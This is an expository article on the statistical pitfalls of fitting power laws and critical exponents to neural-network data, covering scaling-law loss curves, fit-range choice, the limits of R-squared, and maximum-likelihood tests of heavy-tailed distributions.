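# Pitfalls of fitting power laws and critical exponents to neural network data

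## Three things called a power law, and what each is taken to show

A power law is a relation between two quantities in which multiplying one by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. In symbols, y = A·x^(−α), where A is a constant and α is the exponent. For gravity, α = 2, because doubling the distance between two bodies divides the force by four. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log A − α·log x, so a power law is a straight line with slope −α on logarithmic axes.

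Researchers report power laws in many parts of artificial neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to lower the loss, a measure of the network's error. The loss falls roughly as a power law as the size of the network increases, and in some statistics of the weights, the largest values also seem to become rarer according to a power law. Researchers use the exponents to forecast how larger networks will perform and to infer how networks learn. Some also cite them as evidence that a network is at a phase transition, like a magnet at the temperature where it loses its magnetism.

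The term "power law" is used for a curve, a probability distribution and a kind of singular behaviour near a phase transition. Altmann (2024), in *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems*, distinguishes frequency distributions from relations between two variables. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, reviews only distributions and mentions Newton's law of gravity, which is a power law but not a distribution, in a footnote. Much of the neural network literature is less careful about these distinctions, which matters because a method that suits one of these objects can fail badly on another.

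### A curve, a distribution and a singularity

The best-known curve is the loss of a language model, a network that learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out those that encode vocabulary and position. They fitted

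L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076,

where N is the number of parameters and N_c a constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. The same form fitted the loss against the amount of training data, with exponent 0.095, and against computing power, with exponent 0.050. A common variant adds a floor, L(C) = E + A·C^(−α), where C may be any of the three and E is the irreducible loss. In that case the loss itself does not follow a straight line on logarithmic axes. Only the excess L − E does, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out, so one needs a value for E before there is a line to draw.

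Fitting such a curve is regression. The researcher picks the sizes, trains a network at each, and measures its loss. The sizes are known exactly, so all the scatter is in the losses. Each data point requires training a network, so there are often few of them.

With a distribution nobody picks the values of x. The formula gives the probability density of finding a value x, above some tail cutoff x_min:

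p(x) = ((α − 1)/x_min)·(x/x_min)^(−α).

One neural example is the eigenvalues of WᵀW, where W is the matrix of weights between two layers. These eigenvalues measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. The theory of heavy-tailed self-regularisation holds that training gives them a power-law tail. According to *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026), practitioners read an exponent between 2 and 4 as a sign of a well-regularised layer, a higher one as a sign of under-training and a lower one as a sign of over-fitting. Other examples are the noise in the gradient (the error in each training step from using only a small batch of data) and the sizes of avalanches, which are bursts of activity above a threshold.

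Here the exponent is an estimate from a sample, and there is no y to regress on until the analyst makes one by sorting the values into bins. That step does damage. Newman drew a million random numbers from a power law with exponent 2.5. A straight line through the logarithmic histogram gave 2.26 ± 0.02, while maximum likelihood, which works on the raw values, gave 2.500 ± 0.002. The formula, which Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*, also recommend, is

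α̂ = 1 + n/Σ ln(x_i/x_min),

with a standard error of about (α̂ − 1)/√n for n values in the tail. For a layer with 50 eigenvalues in its tail and an estimate of 3.8, the error is 0.4 (own calculation). That is too wide to tell "well regularised" from "under-trained", and it assumes independent values, which the eigenvalues of one matrix are not. The formula also returns an exponent for any data at all, so whether the tail is a power law needs a separate test.

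Singular behaviour near a phase transition has the form

m ∝ |t|^β as t → 0,

where m is the order parameter, a quantity that is zero in one phase and nonzero in the other, and t is the distance from the critical point. The exponent is positive here because m vanishes at the transition. Tamai, Okubo and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks*, studied an example in untrained networks with random weights. They sent two different inputs through the layers. When the spread of the weights, σ_w, is small, the two signals grow more alike with every layer until nothing distinguishes them. When σ_w is large, they stay different however deep the network. The order parameter is 1 − c, where c is the correlation between the two signals deep in the network. For very wide networks of one common design the change comes at σ_w ≈ 1.396,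 and just above that point 1 − c grows as the distance from it to the power β = 1.

The horizontal axis of this plot is therefore σ_w − 1.396. Tamai and colleagues could compute the critical point from a theory of infinitely wide networks, but most researchers must estimate it, often from the same data they use to estimate the exponent. A small error in this estimate can change the exponent substantially. Suppose that 1 − c is exactly proportional to the true distance from the critical point, and that someone measures it at distances from 0.01 to 0.1 but places the critical point at 1.386, less than one per cent too low. The distances then appear to run from 0.02 to 0.11, and the line between the end points has a slope of 1.35 instead of 1 (own calculation).

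### Why physicists expect power laws at some transitions and not at others

All three objects are scale invariant, meaning that a change of units doesn't change their shape. In Newman's example, if computer files of 2 kilobytes are a quarter as common as files of 1 kilobyte, and files of 2 megabytes are a quarter as common as files of 1 megabyte, the distribution of file sizes looks the same at both scales. An exponential is not scale invariant. Doubling x from 1 to 2 divides e^(−x) by 2.7, while doubling it from 10 to 20 divides it by about 22,000 (own calculation).

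Only power laws are scale invariant. Scale invariance means p(bx) = g(b)·p(x) for every factor b. Setting x = 1 gives g(b) = p(b)/p(1). Differentiating with respect to b and setting b = 1 gives x·p′(x) = [p′(1)/p(1)]·p(x). The solution is p(x) = p(1)·x^(−α), with α = −p′(1)/p(1). A loss curve with a floor E is not scale invariant, because it has a characteristic scale, the value of C at which A·C^(−α) equals E.

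A power law should appear wherever a system loses its characteristic scale, as happens at a continuous phase transition. That scale is the correlation length ξ, the distance over which fluctuations in different parts of the system are correlated. In a magnet, ξ is the typical size of a patch of aligned atoms. Near the transition, ξ grows as |t|^(−ν), where t measures the distance from the critical point, and at the critical point it is infinite.

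Newman illustrates the consequence with percolation. Each square of a very large grid is coloured with probability p, and touching coloured squares form clusters. At small p the clusters have a typical area. As p rises towards about 0.593, the mean area grows without limit, and at that value the only remaining length scale is the side of a single square. Redrawing the grid with coarser squares then changes nothing about the large clusters, so the distribution of their areas must satisfy the equation for scale invariance and is therefore a power law. Deep networks have a comparable scale, the number of layers over which the correlation between two inputs settles to its final value. *Deep Information Propagation* (2016) reports that this depth diverges at the transition Tamai and colleagues later studied.

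Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, divides phase transitions into first-order transitions, such as the boiling of water, where the order parameter jumps, and continuous transitions, where it goes to zero without a jump. At a typical first-order transition the correlation length stays finite, so there is no reason to expect power laws. There is even less reason to expect them at a crossover, where the system passes from one behaviour to another with no singularity. For example, the magnetisation of a magnet rises smoothly as it cools in an external field. One can fit an exponent to part of that rise, but its value will depend on which part is fitted.

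These cases are hard to tell apart because, as Kadanoff explains, no finite system has a true phase transition. Its behaviour follows from a finite sum of smooth terms, which cannot produce a singularity. Every real network is finite, so every measured change is smooth at a fine enough scale, and the evidence has to come from how the change sharpens with size (finite-size scaling). A finite system also departs from the power law close to the transition, where theory most expects it to hold, because the correlation length cannot exceed the size of the system. *Universal scaling of fluctuations and correlations across the superfluid transition* (2026) reports that two fitted exponents fell when the fit included points close to the transition.

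The type of transition can be in dispute, as it is for grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but only much later, and rather suddenly, gets new examples right. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, developed a theory for two tasks, one of them modular addition (adding as on a clock face). In their theory, some neurons take up the new solution while others keep the old one, like droplets in vapour. Such coexistence is the signature of a first-order transition. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, also trained two-layer networks on modular addition, but derived five critical exponents of the kind that belong to continuous transitions. Direct measurements agreed with the derived values within 1 to 10 per cent.

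The two results do not flatly contradict each other. Rubin and colleagues vary noise, sample size and width in networks at equilibrium, whereas Chen and colleagues treat training time as the temperature. But critical exponents have their usual meaning only if the transition is continuous, and Chen and colleagues state that their order parameter, the total squared weight, stays nonzero on both sides. They call their thermodynamic terms effective descriptions. They also chose which epoch (one pass through the training data) to treat as the critical point. Fluctuations peaked at epoch 118 and test accuracy rose fastest at epoch 145, and they used 145. The relative distance of epoch 175 from the transition is 0.21 if the transition is at epoch 145 and 0.48 if it is at epoch 118 (own calculation).

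### Power laws without a critical point

Even a perfect power law is weak evidence of criticality, since many other processes produce one. If quantities grow exponentially and stop at exponentially distributed random times, their final sizes follow a power law. The time a random walk takes to return to its start has a power-law tail with exponent 3/2, and the reciprocal of a quantity that fluctuates around zero has one with exponent 2. Rich-get-richer processes produce a range of exponents. Newman, who derives all of these, thinks most observed power laws probably do not come from phase transitions, because a system has to be tuned very precisely to sit at a critical point. The usual reply is self-organised criticality, the idea that some systems move to a critical point without being tuned. Newman regards this as a real mechanism, though probably not a universal one.

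Neural network training can produce power laws without a phase transition. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) analyzes a simple linear model trained on small random batches, where noise multiplies the weights at each step rather than only adding to them. The theory predicts a tail exponent of about 2.90 for the fluctuating weights, and a fit to simulated training gave 2.95 ± 0.06. Most explanations of loss curves don't involve a phase transition either. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained language-model architectures to predict random walks on graphs and found scaling laws even when the correlations in the data had no power-law structure.

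### A ladder of claims

It helps to ask what a given fit is supposed to establish. The claims in the literature roughly increase in strength, and each needs evidence beyond what supports the one before it.

1. The formula summarises the data over the measured range.
2. The formula predicts the behaviour of networks larger than any in the data.
3. The exponent has a definite value, which does not depend on the range or method of the fit.
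4. The system is critical, meaning that it sits at or near a continuous phase transition.
5. The system belongs to a universality class, a set of systems that share critical exponents and scaling functions although their details differ.

Power laws matter most financially when they are used for prediction. Kaplan and colleagues used their fits to advise on dividing a computing budget, and concluded that the best model size grows as the 0.73 power of compute. *Scaling laws literature review* (Villalobos, 2023) recounts that later work with larger models and better-chosen settings found this advice suboptimal. According to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, the steady gains from scale led AI companies to expand training compute about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the industry's capital spending is now approaching $1 trillion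 a year. At that level of spending, a small difference in an exponent can mean a large difference in cost. With a compute exponent of 0.050 and no floor on the loss, halving the loss takes about a million times more compute; with 0.055 it takes about 300,000 times more (own calculation). Forecasting what AI will be able to do also requires predicting task performance from loss, which is unreliable. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) notes that performance on some tasks plateaus or gets worse with scale while the loss falls smoothly.

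A claim that the exponent has a definite value is about the system as well as the fit. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) makes a strong version of this claim by predicting the exponent for loss against data from two measured properties of text, with no free parameters. Such a claim about a loss curve does not require a critical point. For gradient noise, even a definite exponent is in doubt. *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports heavy-tailed noise in every configuration tested. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) reports exponents that mostly stay well above 10 in the top one per cent of values, which is hardly a heavy tail for practical purposes.

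Researchers most often move too quickly when they infer criticality from a power law. *Distributed Specialization* (2025), in its summary of heavy-tailed self-regularisation, attributes the tails in weight spectra to self-organisation towards a critical regime between order and chaos. However, a histogram of eigenvalues contains no control parameter or diverging length, and training noise may account for the tail. *Critical dynamics governs deep learning* (2025) offers more evidence. It identifies a coupling strength above which small differences between signals grow instead of dying out, and shows that this threshold is higher in smaller networks.

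Claims about universality classes need the most evidence. Tamai and colleagues place fully connected networks in the mean-field class, where each unit is in effect influenced only by the average of the others, and convolutional networks, whose units connect only to near neighbours, in the directed percolation class. *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (2025) assigns avalanches in untrained networks to a class named after Barkhausen noise, the crackling of a magnet as its field changes. It bases this on several exponents, a relation between them and the common shape of the avalanches, because many different mechanisms could produce any one of the exponents.

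## The fit range, and what R-squared can and cannot show

Even the weakest claim about a power law, that it summarises the data over the measured range, depends on the length of that range and how the researcher chose it. A short enough piece of any smooth curve looks straight on logarithmic axes, so interpreting an exponent requires knowing how many decades (factors of ten) the fit covers and whether the researcher left out any points.

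### Decades on both axes

People usually count decades along the horizontal axis, and loss curves span many decades there. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, put the range for language models at five decades of model size or more. But the loss covers a much smaller range. With the exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020, increasing model size by six decades reduces the loss by a factor of 10^(6 × 0.076), or about 2.9, which is less than half a decade. For the loss to fall by two decades, model size would have to grow by about 26 decades (own calculation).

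The vertical range matters because some rival formulas can be distinguished from a power law only once the loss has changed a lot. If the loss fell by the same amount with every decade of model size, rather than by the same proportion, the plot on logarithmic axes would bend. But its slope would be inversely proportional to the loss, so it would steepen by only a factor of 2.9 over those six decades.

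Sharma and Kaplan's theory gives another reason not to be too impressed by a long horizontal range. They suppose that a network maps its data onto a d-dimensional surface and divides that surface into cells, with the number of cells proportional to the number of parameters N. Halving the cell width then takes 2^d times as many parameters, and the loss falls as N^(−4/d). They infer that when d is large, the loss should change smoothly over many decades of N, because the cell width hardly changes. An exponent of 0.076 corresponds to a d of about 53. If the theory is right, increasing model size by five decades would then reduce the cell width, which controls the loss, by only a fifth (own calculation).

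Physicists have had this argument before, about fractals. A fractal is a shape that looks alike at every magnification, and the usual evidence for one is a power law between some measured property and the resolution of the measurement. In *The Limited Scaling Range of Empirical Fractals*, Avnir, Biham and colleagues surveyed the experimental papers in the Physical Review journals from 1990 to 1996 that reported a fractal analysis of data. The 96 reports had ranges centred on 1.3 decades, and most lay between 0.5 and 2. One decade is equivalent to about two steps in the construction of the Koch snowflake, a figure made by adding ever smaller triangles to the sides of a larger one, and two steps are too few to make the figure a fractal.

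*Scaling range and cutoffs in empirical fractals* (Malcai, Lidar and colleagues, 1997), the full report of the survey, explains that the ranges were short either because the experimenters could get no further data or because the curve bent. It would help if authors always stated which had happened, because a bend shows that the power law doesn't continue, while missing data leave that open.

Avnir and colleagues thought power laws fitted over one decade were still useful, because they condense the description of a complicated shape and let researchers relate a material's structure to its performance. Often the only alternative is to discard the data. But they argued that a fit alone does not show that the object is a fractal. Replying to Mandelbrot, the mathematician who made fractals famous, they pointed out that the classic measurements of coastlines also span only one to two decades.

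A common rule of thumb is that a power law should give a roughly straight line over at least two decades on both axes. This rule would exclude practically every measured loss curve for language models, even the straight ones. Over six decades of model size, the loss would span two decades only if the exponent were at least 1/3 (own calculation). The rule seems too strict for summarising or predicting the loss, but it is more reasonable for showing that a system has no characteristic scale.

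One can also measure how long a fit range chance alone produces. Jones, Barfield and colleagues did this in *Scale-free behavioral dynamics directly linked with scale-free cortical dynamics* (2023), using recordings of about 10,000 neurons at a time in mouse visual cortex. They picked a neuron at random, averaged the activity of the 50 neurons most correlated with it, and defined an event as a period when this average stayed above its median. An event's size was the area between the curve and the median. They then measured the range of sizes over which a power law met their criteria for a good fit, and repeated all this for 1,000 groups of neurons in each recording.

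With so many groups to search, some would show a long range by chance. To test for this, Jones and colleagues shifted each neuron's activity by a random amount of time and repeated the analysis. The shifts preserve each neuron's own statistics but leave only chance correlations between neurons. In one mouse, the real groups reached 4.5 decades, while the shifted ones never exceeded 2.6. Jones and colleagues concluded that a range of one to two decades, which earlier studies had often accepted, was insignificant compared with chance. The exponents varied widely among groups with short ranges but clustered around 1.0 ± 0.1 among groups with more than 3.5 decades.

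These numbers concern distributions and depend on the recordings and the criteria for a good fit, so they do not apply to a loss curve. The procedure is still useful there. Anyone who searches for a straight stretch should run the same search on a system known to lack a power law and see how long a stretch it finds.

### The window as a hidden parameter

An analyst who can drop points from either end of a plot has two extra parameters to adjust, the endpoints of the fit range. These endpoints do not appear in the fitted formula, and ordinary error bars do not include the uncertainty from choosing them.

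Sharma and Kaplan tested whether 4/α equals the dimension of the data by training "student" networks of many sizes to imitate random "teacher" networks with between 2 and 19 inputs. Among the largest students, the loss departed from a straight line on logarithmic axes, apparently because the optimisation failed, so the fit needed an end point. To choose it without bias, they started from the smallest network and fitted a circle to the first n points on those axes, for every n from 3 upwards, then kept the n that gave the largest radius. A straight line is a circle of infinite radius, so this selects what they call the "most linear" set of points.

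The rule is explicit, and it stops the analyst from choosing the end point that gives a favoured exponent. The paper's main result, the agreement between 4/α and a separate measurement of dimension, does not follow from picking straight stretches. But once the points have been selected for straightness, their straightness is no longer evidence for a power law, because any curve has a straightest part. Noise makes this worse. With only three or four points, a random error can cancel a real bend, and the rule tends to select the windows where that happened.

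Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) chose the fit range partly by eye in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap somewhat. They trained a small model at eight widths from 8 to 1,024. They report that under strong superposition the loss follows a power law in the width however the feature frequencies are distributed, but under weak superposition it does so only if the frequencies themselves follow a power law. They support this by comparing values of R-squared, the share of the variance in the data that a fitted line accounts for.

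The appendix says they chose "the linear part to fit". They dropped the first two points from two of the three curves with strong superposition, which left 1.5 decades, and the first three points from the one curve with weak superposition that was supposed to be straight, which left 1.2. Where a curve was obviously not a line, they fitted all eight points and used R-squared to show how far from a line it was. Some of the difference in R-squared therefore comes from removing the bent parts only from curves that were meant to be straight.

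The result still has support. The fit to one of the curves with strong superposition used all eight points and gave an exponent of 1.01 ± 0.05. A geometrical argument also supports a value of 1, because when many directions share a space of m dimensions, their squared overlaps shrink as 1/m, and the measured overlaps did so. The exponents therefore deserve more weight here than the R-squared values. A reader would still want to compare each published exponent with one fitted to all eight points.

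The effect of the fit range is clearest when a conclusion depends on a small difference in the exponent. An earlier study recorded large populations of neurons in the visual cortex of mice looking at pictures, split the neurons' joint activity into components, and ranked these by variance. The variance fell roughly as a power of the rank. A theory predicted that the response can vary smoothly with the picture only if the exponent exceeds 1 + 2/d, where d is the number of dimensions in which the pictures vary. For natural images d is very large, so the threshold is about 1. The study fitted ranks 11 to 500 out of nearly 3,000, averaged over seven recordings, and got an exponent slightly above 1.

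Davidovich and Roudi (2022) refitted the same data in *Bayesian interpolation for power laws in neural data analysis*. Including the ranks above 500 raised the exponent, and starting the fit at a rank other than 11 could change it dramatically. The exponent also depended on whether they assumed that every value has the same absolute error, that every logarithm has the same error, or that the error of the logarithm grows with rank. These assumptions determine which points most influence the fit. With an exponent near 1, a one per cent error at rank 11 counts about 2,000 times as much as a one per cent error at rank 500 if absolute errors are equal, but the two count equally if logarithmic errors are equal (own calculation). Depending on the noise model, the estimated exponent for the same recording could be above or below 1. In artificial data with a true exponent of 0.96, the wrong noise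 model sometimes gave estimates above 1.

For pictures that varied in only eight dimensions, the threshold is 1.25. The exponents changed in this case too, but every recording gave an exponent above the threshold under every noise model, by about 15 per cent. Davidovich and Roudi therefore accept the conclusion for these simple pictures but consider it undecided for natural images.

Fitting a loss curve involves the same choice about noise, which is usually made without comment. An ordinary straight-line fit to log L assumes that the scatter in log L is the same at every model size. Sharma and Kaplan state this assumption explicitly.

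### Why a high R-squared does not show a power law

Many authors defend a power law by quoting an R-squared of 0.98 or 0.99. The following calculation shows how little this excludes. Suppose that the true curve bends, so that

ln y = a − αu − κu², with u = ln x,

where κ measures the bend. For κ = 0 this is a power law. Let the data contain no noise, and let u run from 0 to W with the points spread evenly. The local slope (up to sign) is the slope of the curve on logarithmic axes at one point. Here it changes steadily from α at the start of the window to α + 2κW at the end.

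Measure u from the middle of the window by writing u = v + W/2. Then

ln y = constant − (α + κW)·v − κv².

Because v and v² are uncorrelated over a symmetric window, the best straight line has slope −(α + κW), the average of the local slopes, and the whole of the κv² term is left over. The variance of v over the window is W²/12 and the variance of v² is W⁴/180. The line therefore accounts for a variance of (α + κW)²·W²/12 and leaves κ²W⁴/180. Dividing the second by the first gives

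1 − R² ≈ κ²W²/(15·(α + κW)²).

If the local slope doubles across the window, then 2κW = α and the right-hand side becomes 1/135. R-squared is then 0.993, whether the window covers one decade or ten. This value depends only on the ratio of the slopes at the two ends, as the table shows (own calculation).

| Largest local slope divided by smallest | R² of the straight-line fit |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.999 |
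| 2 | 0.993 |
| 5 | 0.971 |
| 10 | 0.957 |
| Curve is flat at one end | 0.938 |

In the last row, a curve that has stopped falling by the end of the window still gets an R-squared of 0.94. R-squared can stay high despite the bend because it compares the bend with the curve's total fall, which is large for any curve that falls steadily.

The rival loss curve from earlier falls by the same amount with every decade. If it drops by a factor of 2.9 over six decades, a straight line on logarithmic axes, which represents a power law, still fits it with an R-squared of 0.98. But the rival reaches zero after another 3.2 decades, when a power law with exponent 0.076 would still be at 57 per cent of its value at the end of the data (own calculation).

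In a second set of experiments, Liu and colleagues fitted a power law to every curve, including some for which their theory predicts a different formula. They remark that R-squared stayed fairly high for those curves because the loss falls so slowly. This can be checked in their set-up with 1,000 features whose frequencies are inversely proportional to the square root of their rank. If a network of width m represents the m most frequent features perfectly and ignores the rest, the loss is proportional to √1000 − √m, which is not a power law. At six widths from 10 to 100, as in their experiments, the local slope rises from 0.06 to 0.23, yet a power-law fit has an R-squared of 0.96 (own calculation).

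### Why a low R-squared does not rule one out

R-squared also fails in the other direction. Let the data follow an exact power law with random scatter σ in ln y. With many points spread evenly over the window,

R² ≈ α²W²/(α²W² + 12σ²).

As α shrinks, R-squared falls towards zero, even if the power law still holds and the points lie just as close to the line. Tripling the width of the window cuts the ratio of unexplained to explained variance to a ninth, even if the law and the noise stay the same. Comparing R-squared between studies with different ranges is therefore not very informative.

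In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) asked whether the optimizer, the rule that turns the gradient into weight changes during training, affects the exponent of the loss against model size. They used a simple model in which only the last layer learns, and varied a number s that sets how quickly the variance of the inputs falls off from one direction to the next. For each exponent, they fitted a straight line through five model sizes between 200 and 5,000, a range of 1.4 decades. They left out three smaller sizes because small models often depart from the power law.

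Their appendix marks exponent estimates as unreliable when the fit has an R-squared below 0.8. The two extremes for plain gradient descent were as follows:

| | s = 0.25 | s = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 0.296 | 0.014 |
| Published 95% interval | ±0.041 | ±0.027 |
| R² | 0.985 | 0.251 |
| Typical distance of points from the line (own calculation) | 5.2% | 3.5% |

The fit marked as unreliable has the narrower interval, and its points lie closer to the line. Its R-squared is low because the line is nearly flat. The estimate is still informative because it shows that larger models brought almost no improvement under these conditions.

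A cutoff on R-squared removes shallow slopes and keeps steep ones. The six exponents that Ramani and Jain report for gradient descent average 0.15. Keeping only those with an R-squared above 0.8 would raise the average to 0.21 (own calculation). Ramani and Jain did not discard any values, but anyone who filters a collection of scaling exponents this way will overestimate how much scale helps.

The published intervals are too narrow because they use 1.96 standard errors, which is right for large samples. A line fitted to five points leaves three degrees of freedom, so the multiplier should be 3.18. This widens ±0.027 to ±0.044 (own calculation). The main comparison still holds at s = 2.0, where the method that makes all directions learn equally fast has an exponent of 0.205, well above the corrected interval for gradient descent.

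R-squared alone does not show why some of the fits were poor. Ramani and Jain attribute the low values for gradient descent to a bend in the curve. (Their main text gives values above 0.95 for every optimizer but one, which does not match the appendix.) A bend is plausible, since gradient descent had not finished learning after the 2,000 steps they allowed. At s = 1.0, its loss for the largest model was about 86 per cent above the best possible. This gap grew with model size, so longer training would presumably make the curve steeper. They therefore describe their exponents as specific to a fixed training budget. But noise would also have lowered R-squared, and distinguishing it from a bend requires looking at where the points lie.

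### Seeing the bend

The simplest check is a plot of the residuals, the differences between the points and the fitted line. If the power law holds, the residuals scatter without a pattern. If the curve bends, they have one sign at both ends and the other in the middle. In the formula with κ, the line misses by κW²/6 at the ends and by κW²/12 in the middle. For a slope that averages 0.076 and doubles over three decades, this comes to about 3 per cent and 1.5 per cent of the loss. Such errors are invisible on a plot of the whole curve, but they matter, because with this exponent a model must be about 1.5 times as large to lower the loss by 3 per cent (own calculation).

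A second check is to compute the local slope between neighbouring points,

−(ln y₂ − ln y₁)/(ln x₂ − ln x₁),

and to see whether it stays constant. The next table applies both checks to an invented loss curve, L = 1 + x^(−0.3), whose floor of 1 plays the part of the irreducible loss. A straight line through the seven points on logarithmic axes has an exponent of 0.082 and an R-squared of 0.96 (own calculation).

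| Size x | Loss | Distance from the line | Local slope to the next size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | +6.2% | 0.137 |
| 3.2 | 1.708 | −0.3% | 0.112 |
| 10 | 1.501 | −3.7% | 0.089 |
| 32 | 1.355 | −4.5% | 0.069 |
| 100 | 1.251 | −3.0% | 0.052 |
| 316 | 1.178 | +0.4% | 0.039 |
| 1,000 | 1.126 | +5.5% | |

Both columns show the bend. The residuals go from positive to negative and back, and the local slope falls by more than a factor of three. The fitted 0.082 is an average slope over these particular seven sizes. It does not hold across the range, and it differs from the exponent of the excess over the floor, which is 0.3.

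Adding a u² term to the fit quantifies the curvature visible in the plot. In this example, the extra term accounts for 99 per cent of the variance left by the straight line. The estimated κ measures how fast the slope changes, and its standard error shows how precisely the data determine that change. A researcher who reports only the straight line leaves out this information, even when the line is a good summary.

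Noise in real data limits all of these checks. It affects local slopes most, because they are differences between neighbouring values. If each loss has a random error of 1 per cent and each model is twice as large as the last, a local slope has an error of 0.02, about a quarter of an exponent of 0.076. The curvature term is less affected because it uses all the points at once, but it needs a long range. With eight model sizes spaced evenly over three decades and the same 1 per cent errors, the slope must change by about 0.022 across the window before the change exceeds two standard errors. Over a single decade it must change by 0.066, nearly as much as the exponent itself (own calculation). A curvature term that is not significant over one decade is therefore almost no evidence on whether the curve is straight. This is perhaps the best argument for a long range, and unlike the rule of two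 decades it takes account of the number of points and their noise.

Training several networks of each size from different random starting points measures the noise independently of the fit, and residuals much larger than that noise indicate a bend. Ramani and Jain ran ten such repetitions for every setting. However, they fitted the line to the averages and computed their intervals from the residuals of those averages, so the intervals mix noise with curvature.

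Large databases, however, invariably make deviations from statistical laws statistically significant, as Altmann observes. Real loss curves are probably never exactly straight, so with enough runs a curvature term will always differ detectably from zero. The useful question is then whether the bend is large enough to matter for the purpose at hand. A slope that drifts by 5 per cent over four orders of magnitude hardly affects a summary, but it could decide a comparison with a predicted exponent. Finding out whether another formula describes the bend better requires a separate, formal comparison of curves.

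The last check is to plot the fitted exponent against the endpoints of the fit range. In the invented example, the first four sizes give an exponent of 0.113 with an R-squared of 0.99, and the last four give about half that, 0.053, with an R-squared of 0.98 (own calculation). Each half of the curve looks straighter than the whole, which is why trimming a curve reliably improves R-squared.

Davidovich and Roudi drew this plot for both artificial and real data. In the artificial data, the power law began at rank 11. The estimated exponent changed quickly as they moved the start of the window towards that rank, then levelled off, provided the noise was not too strong. The original study of the mouse recordings had also started its fit at rank 11, but the exponent levelled off later in some recordings and kept drifting upwards in others, which they took as a hint that the formula or the noise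 model was wrong.

A plateau in such a plot is much better evidence for a definite exponent than a single fit. But neighbouring windows share most of their points, so they will give similar exponents whatever the curve looks like. The plateau should therefore extend far enough that the windows at its two ends have few points in common. If there is no plateau, the analyst can still report a slope, along with the window it came from and the direction it was drifting.

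## Testing whether a distribution has a power-law tail

The fit range for a distribution's tail usually needs only a lower cutoff, x_min, because the power law should hold for every larger value. Clauset and colleagues proposed the standard procedure, which is to fit the exponent and the cutoff, test whether a power law could plausibly have produced the data, and then compare the power law with other distributions. Authors often skip the last two steps. According to *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018), many papers claim to use the method but only make a maximum-likelihood fit.

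### Fitting the exponent

Newman's example showed that fitting a straight line to a logarithmic histogram gives a biased exponent. Clauset and colleagues found a larger bias with 10,000 random numbers from the same power law, whose exponent is 2.5. With bins of equal width, they estimated 1.39 ± 0.05, which is more than 20 standard errors too low. Virkar and Clauset (2014), in *Power-Law Distributions in Binned Empirical Data*, attribute the bias to the far tail, where most bins hold one value or none. Empty bins drop out of the fit because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The tail bins that remain lie too high, which flattens the line. Ordinary regression also gives a bin with one value the same weight as a bin with thousands.

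Fitting a line to the cumulative distribution (the share of values above x) works better. In the same test, it gave an exponent of 2.4869 ± 0.0003. This is close to 2.5, but the stated error is about 40 times too small because neighbouring points on a cumulative curve share nearly all their data.

Maximum likelihood picks the exponent under which the observed values are most probable. For n independent values above x_min, the logarithm of that probability is

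ℒ = n·ln(α − 1) − n·ln x_min − α·Σ ln(x_i/x_min).

Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives n/(α − 1) = Σ ln(x_i/x_min), so α̂ = 1 + n/Σ ln(x_i/x_min). The second derivative, −n/(α − 1)², measures how sharply the probability peaks and gives the standard error (α − 1)/√n. For the 10,000 numbers, the estimate was 2.50 ± 0.02.

Whole numbers need a different formula from continuous data. When Clauset and colleagues applied the formula for continuous data to integers with a true exponent of 2.5 and an x_min of 1, they got an estimate of 4.46. Replacing x_min with x_min − ½ in that formula removes most of the error when x_min is about 6 or more.

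### Choosing the cutoff and testing the fit

If x_min is too low, the fit includes values that don't follow the power law, and the exponent is biased. If it is too high, the fit wastes data. Maximum likelihood cannot settle the choice, because each cutoff leaves a different data set. Clauset and colleagues instead use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance,

D = max |S(x) − P(x)| over x ≥ x_min,

where S is the cumulative distribution of the data above the cutoff and P that of the fitted power law. They compute D for every possible cutoff and keep the one with the smallest D. In their simulations this worked well with about 1,000 or more values in the tail.

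The smallest D says little by itself, since even true power-law data never match the curve exactly. The next step measures how large D would be by chance:

1. Generate an artificial data set of the same size. Draw the values above x_min from the fitted power law, and draw the rest at random from the real values below x_min.
2. Fit this data set from scratch, including its own cutoff and exponent, and record its D.
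3. Repeat about 2,500 times, which gives a p-value accurate to about 0.01.
4. The p-value is the share of artificial data sets with a larger D than the real one.

A low p-value is evidence against the power law, and Clauset and colleagues reject it when p is 0.1 or below. Step 2 matters because the cutoff and exponent were fitted to the real data, so they must also be fitted to each artificial dataset.

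A high p-value means only that the power law survives. Other distributions may fit as well or better, and a likelihood-ratio test compares them directly. The analyst fits both to the values above x_min and adds up the differences in log-probability,

R = Σ [ln p₁(x_i) − ln p₂(x_i)].

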